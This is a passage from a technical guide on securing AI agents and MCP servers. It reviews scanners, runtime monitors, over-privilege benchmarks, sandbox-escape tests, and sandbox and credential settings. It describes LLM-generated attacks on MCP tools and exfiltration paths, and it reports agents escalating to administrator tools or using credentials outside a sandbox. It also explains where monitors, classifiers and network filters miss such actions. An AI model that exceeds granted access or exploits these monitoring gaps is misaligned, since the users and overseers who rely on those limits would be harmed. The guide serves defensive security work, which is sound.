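VIPER-MCP, by Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), combines taint analysis, which traces untrusted input to dangerous operations, with automated attacks. It looks for inputs that can run commands, inputs that can redirect the server's network requests, and file paths that can escape the permitted folder. A second pass identifies which tool contains each suspicious code path. A language model then writes requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value, and revises them according to how close each attempt came. Hooks in the running server record whether the value reached the dangerous operation.

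The researchers scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers. They also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Scanner | False alarms among 130 harmless servers | Misses among 130 vulnerable servers |
| :- | -: | -: |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
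| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

VIPER-MCP's overall miss rate is misleadingly low, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the test only because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers. It missed about 16% of those 63, which is still far below the other scanners' overall miss rates.

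Zero false alarms is plausible because VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only after an attack has reached the sink. But the test included only 130 harmless servers, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cisco's scanner, which evaluates tools by their descriptions and server information and so cannot detect a flaw that exists only in the code. The result is still a useful warning to anyone relying on a description-based scanner about what it can miss.

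VIPER-MCP takes about 15 minutes per server, and the results depend heavily on the model that writes the attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 servers because the model refused to write the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered flaws in 83 to 88.

#### MCP-BiFlow

*Unsafe by Flow* presents MCP-BiFlow, a program that traces data in two directions. Like VIPER-MCP, it follows an agent's arguments towards sensitive operations. It also works backwards from each tool's output to check whether it contains outside content or sensitive internal data. These two kinds of data correspond closely to the untrusted-content and private-data labels.

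The program first has to work out which code belongs to which tool, since programmers register tools in many different ways. This explains much of its advantage over general code scanners. On 32 known flaws in MCP servers, the results were:

| Scanner | Flaws detected, out of 32 |
| :- | -: |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL | 1 |

VIPER-MCP is itself built on CodeQL, with custom rules for MCP servers, so CodeQL's poor result reflects its standard rules more than its engine.

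This benchmark contained no harmless servers, so it gives no false-positive rate. MCP-BiFlow's scan of 15,452 repositories gives a rough idea. It flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers. Hou and colleagues reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, or about one alert in five. They caution that this isn't a direct measure of precision, because they applied strict standards before reporting a flaw to a developer. In the first round of review, the most common reason for rejecting a candidate (122 of 216) was that the user's input did not control where the request went.

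Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 involved running code. There is less evidence for the backward direction because all 32 known flaws involved an argument reaching a sensitive operation. In some of them, though, the argument came from outside content.

Both programs look for mistakes in code. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude tools meant to run commands, because running a command through them is expected behaviour. The GitHub MCP case from Invariant Labs would similarly pass, because every tool did what its programmers intended. A server with no taint findings can therefore still be part of a dangerous combination.

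### Monitoring the calls an agent makes

A runtime monitor watches the tool calls in a session. The simplest version sets one flag when text from outsiders enters the context and another when private data does. If the agent calls a tool that can send data out while both flags are set, the monitor blocks the call or asks the developer to approve it.

The marks should work in either order. The agent might query the database for an ordinary reason and then read the stranger's issue with the records already in its context. A monitor that only checks for untrusted content followed by a private read would miss this.

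*ToolGuardian* (2026) demonstrates a related rule with a database tool and a GitHub client, similar to `db_query` and `issue_comment`. Each tool passes a check before installation because neither one on its own both reads sensitive data and sends data out. The monitor denies the workflow only when the agent calls one tool after the other.

Such coarse rules cause many interruptions. A coding agent that fixes reported bugs reads both an issue and some private code within minutes, and every comment it posts after that would trigger the monitor. A finer monitor checks whether the outgoing text derives from the private data. Copied text is easy to match, but a model can also paraphrase a record, or base a decision partly on it without repeating any of it.

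*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares a monitor designed for such cases, NeuroTaint, with an earlier one called FIDES:

| Test scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES flagged |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Marked text passed on | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Data influenced a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source trusted or not labelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless controls with several sources or overlapping topics | 14 | 14 | 9 |

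NeuroTaint caught 62 of the 65 real flows in these groups but also flagged all 14 harmless controls. The controls are deliberately difficult, so this result doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary work. It does show that NeuroTaint cannot distinguish a real flow from a coincidence of topic. A developer who sees too many false alarms will start approving them without reading them.

A monitor captures the agent's real calls, including those to built-in tools, but it can detect a path only when the agent takes it. It therefore has to act before the outbound call runs, because a log entry made afterwards only helps with the clean-up.

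### Changing tools, shells and constant alarms

A label can become wrong after a developer has approved a tool. The server's owner can change the description in an update, or at any time if the server runs remotely. Invariant Labs' scanner had a warning for changed descriptions, W003, and an early version of Agent Scan detected them by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of a text), according to Snyk. A changed hash shows that the description is different, but not whether the change is harmful. If the owner changes only the tool's code, the hash stays the same.

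A team can pin a local server to an exact version and rescan it before each update. It can't do this with a remote server, because only the owner decides which code runs.

If an agent has a general shell, carefully labelling its other tools is almost pointless, because the shell provides a complete path by itself. Labelling individual shell commands doesn't help much either, since a command such as `npm test` can run any code in the project.

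A correct scanner will flag nearly every useful coding agent, because an agent that can read private code and fetch web pages already has a complete path, even without a shell. Some pattern lists go further, such as ZIRAN's, which rates `read_file` followed by `write_file` as high risk even though any coding agent performs that sequence whenever it edits a file. A security team therefore can't use a yes-or-no result to decide which laptops need attention. The list of paths is more useful, as is a comparison with the previous scan, which shows when somebody has added a tool that opens a new path.

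### How to rank the findings

Counting paths is a tempting way to set priorities. In the example setup, removing one tool has these effects:

| Tool removed | Paths closed, out of 36 |
| :- | -: |
| `shell` | 24 |
| `web_fetch` | 20 |
| `issue_read` | 18 |
| `issue_comment` | 12 |
| `read_file` | 9 |
| `db_query` | 9 |

By this measure, the database tool is among the least urgent. Yet it holds an administrator's password, and its nine paths include some of the most damaging. A better ranking asks four questions about each path:

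- **Who can write the text?** An issue that anyone can open is worse than a page that only colleagues can edit.
- **What is the most valuable thing within reach?** Customer records and credentials that can change production systems come first.
- **Who can read the output?** A public comment exposes data to everyone, while a private message may reach only one recipient.
- **Does anything stop the call?** A path that an unattended agent can complete is worse than one where a person has to approve the last step, although people approve many things they shouldn't.

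The path from `issue_read` through `db_query` to `issue_comment` should rank first because anyone can open an issue, the database holds the company's customer records, and anyone can read the reply. The number of paths is useful afterwards for choosing between changes that address equally serious findings. Destructive combinations need the same ranking, except that the third question is whether the company could undo the damage instead of who can read the output.

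### How to test a scanner

A team can test a scanner by planting a small set of tools with a known dangerous path. Snyk includes a deliberately vulnerable server with Agent Scan, but a vendor's own example is an easy test for its scanner.

The team runs the test in a virtual machine or container with no real keys, because some scanners start the servers they examine. The team writes three small tools. The first returns a note that stands in for an outsider's text, the second reads a file, and the third posts text to a test page the team controls. The file contains a decoy credential, which is a made-up key with a string that appears nowhere else.

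| Test | Correct result | What a wrong result means |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Scan all three tools | The scanner reports the path | It misses an obvious combination |
| Remove the posting tool and scan again | The path disappears | It flags the other tools whatever they are combined with |
| Restore the posting tool with a vague description | The scanner still reports the path | It relies on descriptions |
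| Change a description after approval | The scanner reports the change | It would miss a tool that changes later |
| Replace the three tools with the agent's built-in ones | The scanner reports the path | It examines only MCP servers |

The second test provides the harmless comparison that the MCPTox evaluation lacked. It fails if the agent has a built-in web tool or shell, because either one leaves a path open, so the team should turn both off for the first four tests.

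Testing a runtime monitor requires a live session. The team asks the agent to summarise the configuration file and post the summary on the test page, then checks whether the decoy credential appears there and whether the monitor reacted. The test needs no attack text. *MCPHunt* (2026) used decoy credentials in 147 tasks with five models and found that credentials crossed between systems while the agents faithfully carried out ordinary requests. Its method can also check a real setup, provided the decoys are the only credentials present.

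The team should run a second session in which the agent posts something without opening the file. Any alarm in that session is a false positive. Agents vary from run to run, so the team should repeat each session, perhaps ten times. If the model leaves the decoy out of the summary, the session has tested the model's caution rather than the monitor, and the team has to choose a task that does move the decoy. The whole set is worth rerunning after every scanner update, especially while Snyk is changing what its scanner reports.

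## Whether agents use more privilege than a task needs

A scanner lists what an agent could do with its tools. The model also affects how much of that power the agent uses, even when nobody is attacking.

Suppose the company in the example setup adds a tool called `orders_report`, which can only read order totals. The developer asks how many orders came in yesterday. The agent can answer with `orders_report` or with `db_query`, which has an administrator's rights. Both give the right number, but a faulty `db_query` call could delete the orders.

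The over-privileged use rate is the share of cases in which an agent picks a more powerful tool although a weaker one would suffice. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, define such a choice formally. Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $U_i$ be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing $t$ is over-privileged if

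$$\exists\, t' \in U_i \ \text{ with } \ p(t') < p(t).$$

This definition assumes that someone can rank the tools, which is not always possible. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. Benchmarks use cases with a clear ranking, so their rates don't cover tasks like these.

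### How errors push agents towards stronger tools

Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios, each with a task, three weaker tools and three more powerful ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task alone. The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeded. The more powerful tools worked on the first call.

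In June 2026, the researchers reported results for eleven models. Six had rates above 30%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models, seven of which appear in both studies:

| Model | Rate found by Yang and colleagues | Rate found by Parkinson and colleagues | Runs with any powerful tool, in the October study |
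| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The last column is much higher for most models because the benchmark treats a weaker tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it, even though a second call would have worked. An agent that tries all three weaker tools once and then uses an administrator's tool therefore doesn't count as over-privileged. Kimi K2.5, for example, used a powerful tool in 87.3% of the scenarios, but its over-privilege rate is 18.0%. An agent can't know that a retry will succeed, but it could still report the errors to the user before using an administrator's tool.

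A low rate can also mean the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in the October study. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. This is safe, but it leaves the developer's task unfinished. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist.

Most escalation followed an error. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues tested the effect of errors by running the three smallest models without tool errors. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged use rate of 56.6% when tools failed. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%, while Llama's rate did not change.

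The averages may understate the problem for coding agents. In the June study's 67 coding scenarios, the rate was 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.4% for GPT-5.2, each higher than that model's overall rate. But 6.0% is only four cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Convenience and vague requests

Agents also choose overly powerful tools when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in May, tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. The researchers gave every skill and tool one of five privilege levels, from only viewing data to bulk or administrative control. The models saw ordinary descriptions of the skills and tools but not their privilege levels.

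In one test, the model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the other, it received a skill with its full instructions and chose the tools for each of 1,543 requests. The failure rate depended heavily on the kind of request:

| Kind of request | What the model chose | Failures, lowest to highest model |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Clear about what it needs | A skill | 3.3–16.7% |
| Worded as if it needed a broader scope | A skill | 75.3–87.3% |
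| Clear about what it needs | Tools | 4.5–50.9% |
| Mentions several targets | Tools | 12.2–68.0% |
| A broader tool needs fewer details | Tools | 75.0–97.8% |
| Close to the limit of the assigned skill | Tools | 71.1–96.0% |

Failures include empty and unreadable answers, but most were over-privileged choices. Convenience strongly affected which tools the models chose. A narrow tool might need the exact folder and file, while a broad one works on the whole mailbox without further details. The models usually chose the broad one. They were also given the skill's limits in writing and often exceeded them.

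Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged tool choices in 56.0% of cases in FORTIS, against 2.6% in the June study. Part of the gap comes from FORTIS's stricter definition, which counts a tool choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference answer, even an unnecessary read-only one. The skill test avoids this problem by comparing privilege levels, and the same model still failed 40.3% of the time.

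The vague requests are also hard to score, because a broad skill may be a reasonable choice when the user's wording suggests a broad job. A careful assistant would ask what the user meant, but the test required the model to name one skill. FORTIS is therefore good evidence that vague requests and convenient tools lead to broader choices, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

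### Whether labels help more than instructions

Parkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether agents choose powerful tools because they don't recognise them as powerful. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 9/10". They compared these labels with an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same level before moving to a stronger one. They also tested the labels and the instruction together, and a control that labelled each tool with an irrelevant response time.

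These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completion rate rose the most:

| What the agent received | Over-privileged use rate | Any powerful tool | Completed without a powerful tool |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

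Labels alone halved the over-privileged use rate but barely changed how often the agent eventually used a powerful tool. The agent mostly tried the weaker tools first and then escalated. The instruction had a larger effect, probably because it told the agent to retry.

Combining labels with the instruction worked better than the instruction alone on most models. For Kimi K2.5, adding labels raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 19.9% to 30.7%. But it lowered the share from 68.9% to 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.0% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Labels don't reliably help, so they are worth testing on the model a team uses.

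The experiment's conditions also favoured labels, because the costs perfectly separated weak tools from powerful ones in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values in a smaller test, most of the benefit remained. Models can evidently follow labels that are partly wrong, so a team should write the labels itself rather than accept them from an MCP server's owner.

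### Using credentials from outside a sandbox

All three studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The most recent models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in FORTIS. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but tested the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models on 9 November.

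Anthropic has tested some of the newer models for a more serious kind of overreach, in which the agent uses access that nobody gave it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A file, a credential or a simulated internet service outside the sandbox would help the agent finish, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The test covers 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some tasks sound urgent, but none includes an instruction or permission to leave the sandbox.

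Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is outside it, and, most seriously, doing so without reasonable authorisation. 杨 reports that Mythos 5 did this last in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

The newer models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they were much less likely than earlier models to misuse what they found. Anthropic thinks training on boundaries may explain the improvement but has not fully established the cause.

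### From a test rate to a year of work

Even a low rate matters when an agent does hundreds of tasks. Suppose an agent had a 3% chance of misusing an outside credential in each of 200 independent tasks. The chance that it would do so at least once would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{200} \approx 99.8\%.$$

A rate from Anthropic's test can't simply go into this formula to predict misuse in ordinary work, because every scenario in the test contained a weak sandbox and something tempting outside it, and the safeguards of Anthropic's products were off. If only one ordinary task in 50 offered a similar temptation, 200 tasks would include four. With a 3% chance of misuse in each of those four, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 11%.

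The rate could also be higher in ordinary work, because on a laptop without a sandbox the agent can read many credentials without bypassing any barrier. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from a separate behavioural audit. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

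Monitoring real use avoids the artificial temptation. Anthropic reports in its Mythos 5.1 system card that its monitoring found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is a single model response, and one task can take hundreds, so this figure can't directly replace the 3% in the calculation.

The tasks aren't independent either, because one developer's tasks usually share the same files, tools and credentials. In an extreme case, 3% of setups might contain a key that the agent uses on every task without needing it, while the others contain nothing it would misuse. The average rate would still be 3%, but the chance that a particular setup has a problem would stay at 3% however many tasks the agent does. The agent that read all the environment variables on a machine showed a similar pattern, exposing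 passwords in session after session.

A team can get a more relevant estimate from its own records by counting how often the agent used a credential or tool that the task didn't need. It helps to count each project separately, since one that is poorly set up could account for most of the cases.

### What instructions and training can replace

Instructions are cheap and can work well. In Anthropic's test, a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report missing permissions, cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. The October study supports similar advice about failed tools. A developer could combine the two in an instruction file:

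```text
Use the least powerful tool that can do the task.
If a tool fails, retry it before considering a more powerful one.
If permission is missing, stop and tell me. Do not look for other credentials.
```

Training can change the default when nobody has written such instructions, but it has to address privilege directly, because choosing an administrator's tool for a harmless task is a different mistake from agreeing to a harmful one. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged use rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

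Training models specifically to prefer weaker tools lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. The training scenarios were separate from the test scenarios but used the same pattern, in which a failed tool works on the second call. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning that retries succeed, which isn't always true of real tools.

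Instructions, training, and a second model that reviews each action can't guarantee that an agent stays within its limits. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which a classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorisation, supports enforcing refusals outside the model wherever a program can check them, and training the model to fail less often on authorised requests.

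In the example setup, the company can give `db_query` a read-only account so that the database rejects every deletion the agent attempts. The company can also remove `db_query` from tasks that need only order totals. If some tasks require both `db_query` and `orders_report`, the agent has permission to use either, and its instructions and training have to guide the choice.

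## How to cut privileges and keep keys away from the agent

Limits such as a read-only database account hold whatever the model does, but they differ in strength. Removing a tool closes every path through it, while a credential broker leaves those paths open and only keeps the agent from obtaining the key. It makes sense to start with the measures that remove the most access.

### Remove unused tools and servers

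Removing a tool from an agent prevents the agent from misusing it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool, such as `WebFetch`, removes that tool from the model's context, and `mcp__database__*` removes every tool from an MCP server named `database`. Anthropic explains that a narrower rule, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the shell available and blocks only matching calls.

Removing a server that nobody has used for a month has almost no downside, but if the agent needs a server twice a week, someone has to keep turning it on and off.

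Removing a tool doesn't cut off the agent's access if the credential stays behind. Suppose the company removes `db_query` but leaves the connection string in `.mcp.json`. The agent can still read the string and connect with a Postgres client from the shell, so the developer has to delete the credential along with the server.

An agent without a web tool can also reach the internet through a shell. GitHub says that a Copilot session that keeps the shell and allows git commands but forbids `git push` "can't reach the internet". That seems too strong, since other git commands, such as `git fetch`, also contact servers.

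### Narrow each token

The service enforces a token's limits no matter which program uses it. On GitHub, a fine-grained personal access token can cover only selected repositories, grant read-only access, and expire on a chosen date. In the example setup, a token limited to one public repository would prevent both `issue_read` and anyone who stole the token from using it to open private issues.

The database needs a new account. In Postgres, an administrator could create one like this:

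```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reports LOGIN PASSWORD '<new password>'
  VALID UNTIL '2027-01-31';
GRANT SELECT ON order_totals TO agent_reports;
```

`order_totals` is a view (a saved query) that returns daily totals without customer names. The account can't delete orders or read customer records unless the database grants those rights to everyone.

A short token lifetime limits the damage after a leak. Half of the leaks Apiiro found in public settings files were more than 217 days old, so a 30-day token would have expired in at least those cases. A short lifetime does little against an attack in progress, which may need only a minute.

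Using narrow tokens means creating and renewing more of them, and tasks fail when a token expires or lacks a permission. An agent is most likely to look for a stronger key after such a failure, so the old broad token needs to be revoked.

Even a narrow token can permit more than the task needs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that access to an allowed service can include writes and deployments. A service can check that a token is valid for posting comments, but that check doesn't establish whether the developer wanted a particular comment posted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction between holding a valid credential and having authority for a specific action.

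### Separate outside content from private data

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things in one session (a single context window): read text from outsiders, access private data, and post or change things. If a job needs all three, the developer can start a fresh session with different tools or supervise the agent.

Suppose the developer wants to fix a bug from a public issue and check its effect on customers' orders. The first session gets the issue tools and a copy of the public project, but no database access or files from the home directory. The developer reads the result and writes a short description of the bug. The second session gets that description and `db_query`, but no issue tools or web access. Planted text in the issue can affect only the first session, which has nothing private to steal.

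Separating the sessions means the developer has to carry information between them, and the second session lacks the background that the first built up. The separation fails if anything other than the developer carries text across. OpenAI's two-stage labelling job had this flaw because its stages shared a folder. Each session therefore needs its own copy of the project and its own memory files.

Meta also describes a one-way switch within a session. The agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any text an attacker planted stays in the agent's context after the switch, so the session must also lose the ability to change those systems. Otherwise, the attacker could still have the agent delete something. Meta mentions only the loss of communication in its example.

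Claude Code provides a little separation by itself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's web fetch tool reads pages in a separate context window. This reduces the main context's exposure to the page's content but doesn't eliminate it, because some text based on the page still has to return to the main context.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Separate sessions therefore work best with narrow tokens.

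### Sandbox files and network

A sandbox limits a process and everything that process starts. If a sandboxed `npm test` loads a malicious package, the package can reach only what the test runner can.

#### Why a rule against reading a file does not bind the shell

Suppose the developer adds the deny rule `Read(./.env)`. Claude Code checks the rule against the path in each call to its file tools and against shell commands it recognises, such as `cat .env`. But the rule doesn't catch `npm test`, because that command doesn't name the file. The test program opens `.env` itself, under the developer's account, and may print its contents.

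Anthropic says these rules don't cover scripts that open files themselves or recursive searches that never name the file. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect.

A sandbox can block the test program too, because the operating system checks the process when it opens the file, however the command is worded. But Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so a `denyRead` entry in its settings doesn't stop the built-in file-reading tool. The University of Vermont describes the shell and the file-reading tool as two routes to the same files, each with its own controls. A `Read` deny rule covers both routes when the sandbox is on, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

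This configuration, in a project's `.claude/settings.json`, keeps shell commands away from the home directory and from three project files that often hold keys:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": [
        "~/", "./.env", "./.mcp.json",
        "./.claude/settings.local.json"
      ],
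      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule for the narrower path takes precedence, so commands can read the project but not the three files. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but `failIfUnavailable` makes the program exit instead. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may request to retry it outside the sandbox. A saved allow rule for that command also approves the retry without a prompt, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false.

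The sandbox disrupts some ordinary work. Docker doesn't run inside it, most database drivers can't connect from it, and programs installed in the home directory need their own exceptions. A developer can exclude a command from the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that the command then runs with full access. If that command runs a script in the project, the agent can edit the script first, and its changes will run outside the sandbox.

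#### Why a list of allowed sites can still leak

A network filter usually checks the name of the site, not what the agent sends there. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* says its rules match domains and ignore the rest of the address. If the allowlist includes `github.com`, the filter can't distinguish a push to the company's repository from an upload to a stranger's. The screenshots that agents published on GitHub went to a site that most developers would have allowed.

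Package registries have the same problem, because developers publish packages there as well as download them. Removing the developer's publishing token helps only partly, since an attacker could supply their own. A company mirror that serves packages but refuses uploads is safer.

The filter can also misidentify where a connection goes. Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name the program supplies and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting. A company that needs stricter filtering can run its own proxy that decrypts and inspects requests.

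Cutting off the network completely also requires `strictAllowlist`, which makes Claude Code refuse every site that isn't on its list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, but without this setting, commands in auto mode can still reach sites that the model names and the classifier approves. `strictAllowlist` works only in user settings, managed settings or the `--settings` option, so a repository can't supply it.

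#### What four agents enforce by default

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | Can sandboxed commands read keys in the home directory? | Sites they can reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | Yes, unless a rule denies it | None until the developer or the classifier approves one |
| Codex | Yes | A custom profile (beta) can prevent it | None |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Yes, including `~/.ssh` | A built-in list of developer sites |
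| Copilot CLI | No | Mostly not, but stored package-registry tokens are readable | Any public site |

Codex has the strictest network default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says local commands have no network access and can write only in the workspace. To block reads of particular files, a developer needs a permission profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes and which is still in beta. A developer can run a command through `codex sandbox` to test whether it can read a decoy file in the home directory.

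Cursor's *Run Modes* lists `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and several cloud storage domains among the sites allowed by default, and an agent could upload data to them. A developer can drop the default list and allow only named sites. Another setting, available since October 2026, makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project.

Copilot's sandbox still allows internet access after a developer turns the sandbox on. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that adding one allowed site blocks all others, apart from some local addresses. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, Copilot's also covers local MCP servers by default.

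### From 36 paths to none

Four changes close all 36 data-theft paths in the example setup. The first removes the shell's access to the network and key files, which eliminates all three of its roles if the project's code is not secret and its packages are trustworthy.

| Change | Untrusted content | Private data | Outbound | Paths | Work lost |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | :- |
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | |
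| Sandbox the shell, with no network and no key files | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Installing packages, pushing code and calling web services |
| Limit `web_fetch` to fixed, trusted, read-only documentation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Searching the open web for an error message |
| Limit the issue token to one public repository | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Handling issues in other repositories |
| Remove `issue_comment` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Posting replies |

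Sandboxing the shell makes the largest difference. After the third change, two paths remain from `issue_read` to `issue_comment`, one through `read_file` and the other through `db_query`. Removing `issue_comment` closes both, and the developer can still paste the agent's draft reply into the issue.

The final product stays zero even if the assumption about code or the one about packages is wrong. In that case the shell regains a role and the intermediate counts rise, but there is still no outbound tool. The result does depend on the shell having no network access and on outsiders being unable to see what the agent requests from the documentation site.

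A company that wants the agent to answer issues can keep `issue_comment` and instead cut off the agent's access to private data by removing `db_query` and limiting `read_file` to the public project. The developer can use the database in a separate session that has no issue tools.

With zero paths, the agent can't complete a theft by itself, but it could still copy a private file into the project, where the developer might push it to the public repository without noticing. It could also change a test that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, so someone has to read the changes before running or pushing them. The agent can still run destructive commands through `db_query` until the database account is read-only.

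### Human approval and automatic review

Requiring approval keeps a tool available but adds a check before each use. The check takes the developer's attention, or delays the agent if nobody is there to answer, and it fails when people stop reading the prompts.

The evidence on attention is discouraging. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode 11%. Putting one of these testers behind auto mode would barely help. If their mistakes were independent, the share that got past both would be

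$$0.11 \times 0.864 \approx 9.5\%.$$

A developer who sees one prompt a day may read it more carefully than one who sees fifty, so this figure may understate how useful a person could be in that position.

Vendors have been moving towards automatic review. Cursor made it the recommended default on 29 May 2026, a week after it stopped offering new users a mode that requires approval every time. Codex sends approval requests to the developer unless automatic review is on, as it is for OpenAI's own staff. Copilot offers automatic review as one of several permission levels. Cursor and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* both warn that the reviewing model can make mistakes.

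There is still little data on those mistakes. The 17% miss rate for Anthropic's classifier comes from only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks on Codex succeeded less than a third as often with automatic review as with full access. But full access also turns off the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Most of these figures come from tests that Anthropic ran or paid for, and Anthropic has its own reviewer to promote.

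Automatic review still looks better than asking a person about every command, but the more reliable way to reduce prompts is to make fewer actions need approval. Anthropic argues for sandboxing on these grounds. Codex also works this way, and its reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval.

The developer can then reserve manual approval for actions that are visible to outsiders or irreversible, such as creating a public repository or deploying to production. Running a command outside the sandbox should also require approval. Microsoft advises checking the tool's actual inputs, because the agent's explanation may not match them.

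### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate process that holds the real key and uses it on the agent's behalf. Copilot's version, which GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes, works like this:

1. The developer names the environment variable that holds a key and the sites that may receive it.
2. When the agent runs a command, the sandbox replaces the key in that variable with a meaningless placeholder.
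3. The command sends a web request with the placeholder where the key should be.
4. The request passes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
5. If the request is going to a permitted site over HTTPS, the proxy inserts the real key and forwards it.
6. At any other site, the placeholder is worthless.

The payment key from the earlier example would need this entry in Copilot's personal settings file:

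```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": {
        "PAYMENT_API_KEY": { "injectHosts": ["api.payments.example"] }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

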